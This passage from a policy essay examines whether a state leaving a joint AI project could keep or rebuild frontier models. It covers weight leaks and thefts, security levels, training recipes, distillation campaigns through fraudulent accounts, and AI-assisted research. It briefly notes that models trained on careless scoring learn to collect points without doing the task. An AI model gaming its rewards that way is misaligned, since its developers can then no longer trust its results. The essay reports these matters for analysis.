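The best-known leak involved Meta's LLaMA models. In February 2023 Meta offered their weights to researchers who applied, and about a week later someone posted them on the message board 4chan. Copies spread across the internet. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people who had already downloaded them kept them. The models were weak by today's standards, but the case is still useful because no one seems to have broken into anything. Meta had given the weights to many people on the understanding that they would keep them to themselves, and at least one apparently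 did not. A joint project that gave each member a copy would rely on the same kind of understanding, though with fewer recipients and much more at stake.

Since then, many developers have released weights on purpose. Websites can delete a released model, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no one can recall every copy. Some of the released models are now very capable. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Moonshot says still trails the best American models but beats some of them at certain tasks. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at about the level of Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had judged it too dangerous for general release. Beijing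 has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. It could withhold future models, but people abroad would still have the ones they have already downloaded.

Open releases also limit how much a departing state gains from keeping a copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at less than a year. If a state can soon download something as good, it doesn't matter much whether it returned the project's model. Commey's model gives this a simple form. If a state finds substitutes at a steady rate $\lambda$ per year, the chance that it has one by time $t$ is

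$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

For well-resourced adversaries, Commey uses a baseline rate of $\lambda = 0.95$ per year, which implies an average wait of just over a year for a substitute and a 61% chance of one within the first twelve months. The rate is an assumption, and it covers every route to a substitute, including theft and home-grown development. It would be far too high if the joint project were well ahead of everyone else, which is when its members would most want to recall the weights.

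### Thefts

Confirmed thefts of model weights are rarer than leaks and releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there was no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (as xAI is now also known). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and details of their defences. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a single click. Reuters' report on the letters (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*) says there are many cases of distillation by Chinese companies but few known cases of stolen weights. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

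The small number of known thefts is only mildly reassuring. A theft can go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place, and a company that does discover one has commercial reasons to say little.

The facts of a break-in can emerge slowly, as they did that autumn at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models, mostly open-weight ones, for other firms. On 6 October it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials, and it first said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October intruders got into its development machines through a security failure at an outside cloud provider. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that, more than a month after the first discovery, the company confirmed that outsiders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the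 second time in several weeks*, relaying a Bloomberg report, describes the weights as partially created models and connects them with the first break-in. The intruders may therefore have only fragments or half-trained versions. Since Fireworks specialises in open models, these were probably customers' adaptations rather than a leading developer's flagship model.

### Whether owners can guard the weights

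If nobody can get weights back, the owner's best hope is to stop them leaving, and there is a reasonable case that it can. A report on protecting AI developers' methods by RAND, an American research organisation, points out that weights can stay on a few secured servers. The methods are scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and someone can give away a valuable idea in one sentence. Nobody can pass on a trillion weights that way. On this argument, weights are the easiest part of AI know-how to protect, because the owner can concentrate its defences on a small number of machines.

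How much security a developer needs to protect its model weights depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels. The table follows the wording in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

| Security level | Attacks the system can probably stop |
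|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions (a plausible claim, not a likely one) |

Developers say little about how secure their weights are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some have publicly committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public commitment on security. Outsiders' estimates are similar. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4,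 and added that no company states this publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a more recent commentary by attacksurfaceai, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. None of these sources puts the industry at a level meant to stop a capable state.

Developers also have a commercial reason not to raise their security much further on their own. In its safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for a model that could automate AI research, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it. Level 5 (SL5) is further off. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published only a first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026.

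A joint project might protect weights from theft better, because governments would run it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND's finding that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. Governments can share classified warnings about attackers and guard buildings. But some of the necessary measures, such as securing the supply of hardware, would probably take years, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

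But RAND's scale has a gap when applied to a joint project. It places insider threats at SL3 and state threats at SL4 and SL5, and a member state preparing to leave would be both. It could have the resources of an intelligence service and staff with legitimate passes. In April 2026 two US senators asked nine AI companies how many Chinese nationals they employed and how many of those had privileged access to weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). The senators regarded such access as a danger to find and limit, whereas a joint project would probably give it to staff from several countries on purpose.

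The phrase "a few places" also fits an unreleased model better than one in wide use. To serve many users, a developer runs many copies at once, often in several data centres, and each copy needs a full set of weights. If outside companies host some of them, the weights are only as secure as the least secure host. Fireworks is one example. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes an earlier one, in which security researchers from the company Wiz got into three hosting platforms and reached customers' private models on all of them. The researchers reported the flaws, and the platforms fixed them.

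The argument for guarding weights holds if the project keeps them on a few of its own machines, uses no outside hosts, lets very few people read the file, and defends the site against states. It must do all this from the end of training, because even one leak can't be undone. Members would then use the model remotely, as customers do. Some governments might refuse those terms, because a host that can cut off a departing member can also cut off one that has stayed but fallen out with the others. The members with the most reason to fear this would push hardest for their own copy.

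## Training recipes: how they spread and how much skill they need

A copy of the weights gives a departing state one model, which begins to fall behind as soon as the state leaves. To make a better one, the state needs a training recipe. A recipe is harder to guard than weights because parts of it can leak separately, through published papers, engineers who change jobs, or the answers that the finished model gives its users.

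### The parts of a recipe

Developers use automatic filters to discard most of the text they collect, and decide how much of the rest should be code, mathematics or any particular language. An engineer can copy the filters and the proportions in seconds. Knowing which kinds of text help is harder to pass on, because developers learn it by training models on different mixtures and seeing which models turn out worse.

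The architecture is the layout of the model's calculations, and the settings control things like how quickly the weights change during training. Both can be described in a few pages. But settings that suit a small model can ruin a large one, and it takes experience to know which ones may stop working as the model grows.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software makes the successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a simple way of doing this in 2024. The model writes several answers to one question, a program gives each answer a score $r_i$, and training pushes each answer up or down in proportion to

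$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the whole group of answers. If one answer in four is right and scores 1, while the others score 0, the right answer gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Anyone can copy the formula. The labour is in assembling thousands of tasks with reliable automatic scores, because a model trained on careless scoring learns to get the points without doing the task.

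Cluster engineering keeps the chips working together. According to Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, training on up to 16,384 chips was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or once every 2.8 hours on average. Software can restart a run from the last saved copy, and a departing engineer could take that software with them. But a fault the software doesn't recognise needs someone who has seen a similar one.

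Developers also test many ideas that don't work, and a newcomer who knows which ones failed can skip them. Some of this knowledge is in logs, but much of it is in people's memories, often as little more than "we tried that and it didn't help".

### What developers publish

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, data or training method, citing competition and safety. Chinese developers have published far more. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model (December 2024) describes the architecture, the main settings and the methods that kept 2,048 chips in use. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 (July 2025) describes a modified procedure for adjusting the weights. The company used it to train a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens without any of the sudden jumps in error that can ruin a run.

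Both companies left things out, and the omissions follow a pattern.

| Part of the recipe | What a file can hold | What people carry | What DeepSeek and Moonshot published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Filters, proportions, the data itself | A sense of which text helps | The amount of text and an outline of how they processed it, but not the text |
| Architecture | All of it | Very little | Nearly everything |
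| Settings | The values used | Which values to change at a larger scale | The main values |
| Reinforcement learning | Algorithm, tasks, scoring programs | How to write tasks that a model can't cheat | The algorithm, but not the full set of tasks |
| Cluster engineering | Code and fault logs | Diagnosis of unfamiliar faults | The design and some of the code |
| Failed experiments | Logs, if anyone kept them | Much of the rest | A few examples |

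In the V3 report, DeepSeek put the cost of training at about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at $2 each. The figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. A follower who reads the report still has to pay for a training run, but can skip many of the experiments that led to the design.

Publication also makes it harder to recall know-how by letting it go out of date. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers, but didn't explain how the training worked. A state that had left a hypothetical joint project that summer would have missed the most important change in training recipes in years. Four months later DeepSeek published its own version of the method, with a model called R1, and the state could have read about it for free. The remaining members of a project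 can keep their own methods secret, but they can't stop an outside rival from finding a similar method and publishing it. If outside developers stopped publishing, a departing state would lose this help.

### Staff who change jobs

The founding of Anthropic is probably the closest AI parallel to a junior partner breaking away. In late 2020 and early 2021 a group of staff left OpenAI, among them Dario Amodei, who had led its research, and Tom Brown, the first author of the paper on GPT-3. Without GPT-3's weights, they trained a competing model, Claude, and released it in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Mistral, a French company, built a smaller model more quickly. Three researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded it in spring 2023, and that September it released a model that, by Mistral's own tests, beat a Meta model nearly twice the size. Two of the three had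 worked on Meta's earlier models.

In both cases, a small group remembered enough to start again. They also had investors and could buy or rent whatever chips they could afford. Engineers who went home to a state with few chips would be able to do less with the same knowledge.

The courts have dealt mainly with people who took files. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account while starting a company in China. Nearly all of it concerned cluster engineering, meaning the design of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. He had told investors that his company would reproduce Google's computing platform and improve on it. The jury didn't have to decide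 whether he could have built anything with the files. In a civil case filed in August 2025, xAI alleged that a former engineer had copied confidential files as he prepared to join OpenAI.

A country's skill does not always come from returning staff. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of DeepSeek's researchers in 2025 and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. Nearly all the successful nuclear programmes began by sending scientists abroad. DeepSeek seems to have relied much less on foreign training, perhaps because its staff could read most of what they needed and had chips to practise on.

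### Distillation

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, lets a follower get some of a recipe's results without knowing the recipe. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes a clear case, which was legitimate because the company owned the original model. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1, to train several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47.0%. According to the paper, going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A developer that only distils learns little about how to build a better model to distil from.

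Most of the figures on unauthorised distillation come from Anthropic, which has an interest in tighter rules against its Chinese competitors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a letter to US senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June 2026, Anthropic alleged that almost 25,000 accounts connected with Alibaba's AI laboratory had generated over 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The letter emphasised software engineering and tasks that a model carries out over many steps, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

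The later totals in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) are even higher, with over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July, more than 23 million by Moonshot in the same months, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of Alibaba's exchanges came after the period the letter covered. Either the accusation did little to slow the campaign, or Anthropic got better at recognising it.

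In September 2026 the US government backed the general charge when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese AI companies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, the name Zhipu uses abroad. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They believe Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but doesn't direct it.

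The public evidence that distillation was "core" is thinner than the evidence that the campaigns took place. A few months before the advisory, Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions on the companies, said the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any one laboratory. The advisory lists R1 among the models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of American models, but DeepSeek had told reviewers at the journal *Nature* in 2025 that R1 did not learn from copied OpenAI reasoning, though the web pages used to train its base model may have included some AI-written text.

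If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the 28.8 million exchanges in the letter would hold about 58 billion tokens. That is less than 0.4% of the text on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2, far too little to replace the first and largest stage of training. But 28.8 million exchanges is 36 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used for its own distilled models, so it is ample for the later stages, in which a model learns to write software or work through a long problem. On these figures, distillation could account for much of what makes a follower's model useful, but the follower would still have to build the base model itself.

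In an April 2026 memo, reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the White House conceded that distilled models don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, though they can compete on price. Anthropic also argues that distilling at this scale requires advanced chips.

Anthropic says it saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. This may be the most useful detail for a joint project, because an unreleased project model would have the same protection against outsiders. Once a company sells access widely, that protection is hard to restore. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells Chinese customers access to American models at 70% to 90% below the official price. The customers include students, professors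 and hobbyists as well as AI companies, so closing one company's accounts has little effect on the market. Some resellers also keep the conversations and sell them as training data.

Without needing a grey market, a member state's ministries could use the model openly for years and save every answer. After the state left the project and lost access, it could still train a model on those answers. This is an inference, but a project that relied on remote access to protect its weights would also have to account for stored answers.

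### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

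The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured cyber skills separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The lag Epoch measured grew slightly while the one AISI measured shrank, but neither change is large enough to call a trend.

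The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones may understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. But testers may reach open Chinese models through outside hosting companies that run them badly, which would make the private results overstate the gap. AISI and its American counterpart also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, though ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A model can be only months behind and still do much worse when the best models are improving fast.

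The developers who trail by four months are strong in their own right, so these numbers don't show that anyone can copy a frontier recipe in half a year. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 advanced chips before the United States restricted their sale. Alibaba is one of the world's largest cloud companies. These developers also do original research, and developers elsewhere have adopted some of their methods. A follower needs a recipe, chips, data and experienced staff together, so it has to wait for whichever comes last. These companies already had most of them.

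The measurements are also biased toward the most successful developers. Epoch compares the best closed model with the best open one, but most developers of open models are further behind, and a departing member would be a single developer that might not be among the best. There is a bias in the other direction too, because a departing member would have worked inside the project, whereas the Chinese companies had to infer American methods from outside.

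All the routes contribute to the lag, which limits what closing one of them can do. In Commey's model of how adversaries find substitutes for a withheld model, the rates of independent routes add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the baseline rate of 0.95 per year came equally from publication, staff movement and distillation. Ending distillation completely would leave

$$\lambda = \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.95 \approx 0.63$$

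and the average wait would rise from about 1.05 years to 1.58. Six extra months could be worth having, but a determined follower would still get there. In practice the routes aren't independent either, since an experienced engineer gets much more out of a published report than a novice does.

### How much craft a large run still needs

In 2022 Ben Cottier, then working with the research group Rethink Priorities, studied how models like GPT-3 had spread. He concluded that the main obstacle for developers who followed was access to compute, and the second was finding people with the necessary machine-learning and engineering skill. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta published OPT-175B, an open attempt to match it, two years later.

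Meta also published the logbook of that run, which is the best public record of the practical skill involved at the time. Over about two months on 992 chips, hardware faults forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. When the error began to climb, the team slowed the changes to the weights and went back to an earlier saved copy. By 2024, according to its Llama 3 report, Meta was using more than sixteen times as many chips and needed significant manual intervention only three times in 54 days. Engineers had written much of the old skill into software, a form of explicit knowledge that a departing member could copy.

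OpenAI staff described something similar in a recorded conversation in April 2025. They said training GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and almost all of the company's effort, but one of them guessed that five to ten people could now retrain a model at the level of GPT-4, which was then about two years old. They would have OpenAI's code, data and machines, so the guess doesn't directly apply to a state that leaves with only its people. But it suggests that few experts are needed to reach an old level, and that most of the skill is needed to reach a level nobody has reached before.

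Money and chips have not always been enough even to keep up. In 2023, Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, that took about $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, four and a half times the compute used to train Meta's Llama 2, which had 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of data. Falcon scored only slightly higher than Llama 2 on Hugging Face's public ranking. The institute had the chips and could read the same papers as everyone else, but it got much less performance per unit of compute than Meta did.

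Meta had its own disappointment in 2025, although few organisations had more chips. In April it released two Llama 4 models to a poor reception, and it postponed the largest, reportedly because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, hired its founder to lead Meta's AI work, and offered very large sums to researchers at rival laboratories. The failure could have been due to bad management rather than a lack of skill, but Meta evidently thought it was short of skilled people.

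Nuclear weapons programs had similar failures, including Livermore's first two tests, but took much longer to recover from them. Testing a new weapon idea required fissile material, a test site and months of preparation, while an AI researcher can try an idea on a small model overnight. Within days of R1's release, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced its central effect in a small model on a number puzzle, for about $30. The small model was far less capable than R1, but the result showed the team that the method worked.

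Small tests can also predict large runs. For GPT-4, OpenAI trained a series of much smaller models and fitted a curve of the form

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error, $C$ the training compute, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants found from the small runs. The curve predicted GPT-4's final error accurately from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. If a full run cost $100 million, each test would cost $10,000 or less. American weapons designers had rougher predictions to work from and took years to train. Someone who can run hundreds of cheap experiments a year should learn faster, so a gap in skill ought to protect the remaining members of an AI project for less time than it would have protected a nuclear power.

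A team needs chips for those experiments, and some faults appear only at full scale. During the GPT-4.5 run, OpenAI's engineers spent a long time on what looked like several separate problems before tracing them to one rare bug in a standard function for adding numbers. Iran's engineers lost time to centrifuge problems in much the same way. If a state left with a few veterans of such runs, they would recognise this kind of trouble. Otherwise, it might try asking a model, as some developers already do. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, used Claude to launch and monitor its training runs.

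## Whether the model can replace the experts a departing state loses

An AI model can help build the next model, whereas a bomb can't help anyone design the next bomb. The model can write training code, watch a run, trace a fault and explain a method to someone who has never used it. A state that leaves a joint AI project with the weights but without the engineers may therefore take some of their skill with it, in a file it can copy. A frontier model is a little like the textbook that one American weapons designer gave up writing, except that it can also do some of the engineering work.

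A copied model has no equivalent in the nuclear cases, because nobody can recall it. A senior nuclear partner could at least slow the other side down by calling its own experts home, as Moscow did.

Unless the project had also trained the copy on internal records, the copy would probably have a large gap in its knowledge of what this project had tried and dropped. It would still know how people train models in general. This is an inference from how models learn, which is mostly from published work and from examples their developers prepare.

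### Building a successor with the model's help

Suppose a departing state tries to train a better model with two dozen good programmers who have never worked on a large training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses Epoch AI's classification, which divides such work into six phases: deciding what to do, designing it, building the code and datasets, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them. AI agents, models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out tasks over many steps, help much more in some phases than in others.

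The state's leaders have to decide how large a model they want, what it is for and how many chips to give it. An agent can set out the options, but there is little sign that developers let agents choose. At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of agents' output in August 2026, although the use of agents had grown in every category since January.

Agents can do most of the building. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The state would still have to supply the data and people to check the code. Anthropic found that once Claude was writing that much of the code, human review became the bottleneck.

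Novices would once have needed a veteran most when running the training, and agents have become good at this work. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The same work would normally have taken a person two or three days. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

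All of this uses chips. By mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. At the median rate, the state's 24 programmers would use about $14,400 of inference a day. A state with its own copy of the model wouldn't pay those prices, but it would still need the chips to run it. Experiments need far more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A follower can skip some of those experiments, but a state that set aside chips only for the final run would have far too few.

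### What the developers' own figures measure

Anthropic's 80% is a share of lines of code, and more lines don't necessarily mean more progress. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could with no model. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

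In September, Anthropic published an index meant to measure work instead of code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic judged from internal records, such as Slack messages, that 26% of its AI research and development had reached AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% had reached at least AL3, where Claude may do large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5.

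OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

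Even if these numbers are all right, they describe models working for people who already know how to build frontier models. Someone has to notice an agent's mistakes before correcting them, and a state that had lost its experts would have lost the people who notice. So we can't infer from the 26% what share of the missing staff a copy of Claude could replace. It might be less than a quarter, because nobody would be there to correct the model, or more, because debugging and setting up machines are hard for novices and fairly easy for the model.

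In one test, Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An inexperienced team would take more wrong turns, so it should gain more from the advice, but it would also find it harder to tell when the advice was bad.

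### Work with a score and work without one

Models do best when someone has fixed the goal and a program can score the result. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and tells it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 managed a threefold speed-up on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, so the comparison with a person means more than the number itself.)

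In a more ambitious trial, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week closing roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which is a serious drawback for a state planning a large training run without experienced researchers.

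Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on work that has no built-in score. They gave the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

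The agents did all of the engineering except for one software bug, which the researchers had to fix. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

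Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had their own answers to the same questions, knew that an AI had written them. But the result was not close, since the agents' own automated reviewer never accepted a draft either. A bigger reason for caution is that developers have since released stronger models, some of which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test.

They also say they don't know how much of frontier development is open-ended research and how much is improving a known score. For a departing state, the mix would depend on its goal. If it only wanted to match what the project had already achieved, it would know the target was reachable and could measure its progress with ordinary benchmarks. That is much closer to the work agents do well. A state that wanted to overtake its former partners would need new ideas, and would run into the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found.

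Scientists elsewhere seem to divide the work in a similar way. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* reports on an Anthropic study of 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. Forming ideas and hypotheses takes about 7.1% of researchers' working time, but accounted for 4.2% of their sessions with Claude and 2.1% of those with its coding tool. These figures measure what researchers chose to delegate, which may be less than the model could do.

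### Whether the help speeds up progress

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, reported no sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. On 5 November METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside estimate. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR saw Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Using Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes values below two, the estimate doesn't clearly contradict the system card.

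METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though it called that share very uncertain. It also warned that the index may overstate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. In informal polls, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. The gap between 12 and 1.9 is probably due partly to exaggeration and partly to time spent waiting, because faster coding doesn't shorten a training run or produce more chips. According to METR, Anthropic's staff still use the models mainly as assistants.

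Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check much of this. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, explained in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap" to go faster. If he is right, knowing how to use a model for research is valuable, and having the weights doesn't provide that knowledge. Staff who had worked on a joint project would take some of it home with them.

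Cunningham and colleagues worked out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no additional researchers or chips. A departing state that could neither hire experts nor buy hardware would be in roughly that position. Their condition is

$$r \times u \times s > 1$$

where $r$ is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort, $u$ is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and $s$ is the number of points gained each time efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. They put $r$ at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, and $s$ at about 6.5. So $u$ must exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15. Each new point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

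Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by spreading the fourfold boost that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Since $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, each point corresponds to a gain of about 9%. At that rate, one extra point leads to only about 0.6 of another, so progress would continue but gradually slow down. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

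On these numbers, a state couldn't rely on its copy of the model alone to catch up with the frontier. Even without a self-sustaining loop, though, a modest gain per point could save a small team a great deal of work. But the remaining members would get the same kind of help from newer models, so the state would be trying to catch up with rivals who were also speeding up.

### How far the barrier has fallen

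The table lists the kinds of skill that people take with them when they leave a training project, with a judgement, based on the evidence above, of how much of each a current model could supply.

| Skill | What a copied model could supply |
|---|---|
| Writing and speeding up training code | Most of it, if someone can review the result |
| Diagnosing unfamiliar faults | Much of it, if it has access to the cluster |
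| Choosing data and settings | Many small tests, but no assurance that the results hold at scale |
| Writing tasks that a model can't cheat | Drafts, which people would have to check |
| Knowing when to abandon an idea | Little |
| Remembering the project's failed experiments | Nothing, unless the project trained it on the records |

A departing state with the weights would therefore need fewer experts than one without them, but still some. The most valuable would be those who can tell a real result from a false one, and losing them would hurt the state much more than losing its programmers.

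The developers' figures can't show whether a model has removed the need for experts, because they all come from organisations full of experts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, among other measures. That would show whether experts were handing over more of their work, but not whether novices could manage without them.

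A more direct test would be a new version of the Nth Country Experiment. Programmers who had never trained a large model would receive the weights of a frontier model and a fixed stock of chips, and would try to train a model to a known level of performance without consulting an expert. A second group of novices would work without the frontier model, and a team of veterans would attempt the same task. The organisers would compare how much compute each group used, including failed runs. The gap between Falcon 180B and Llama 2 gives a rough idea of how much extra compute a team can need when it lacks skill. If the novices with the model needed little more compute than the veterans, tacit knowledge would no longer be a barrier to catching up. To show that it was no longer a barrier to leading either, those novices would have to beat the veterans' best model using a method that nobody had given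 them.

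## Compute compared with fissile material

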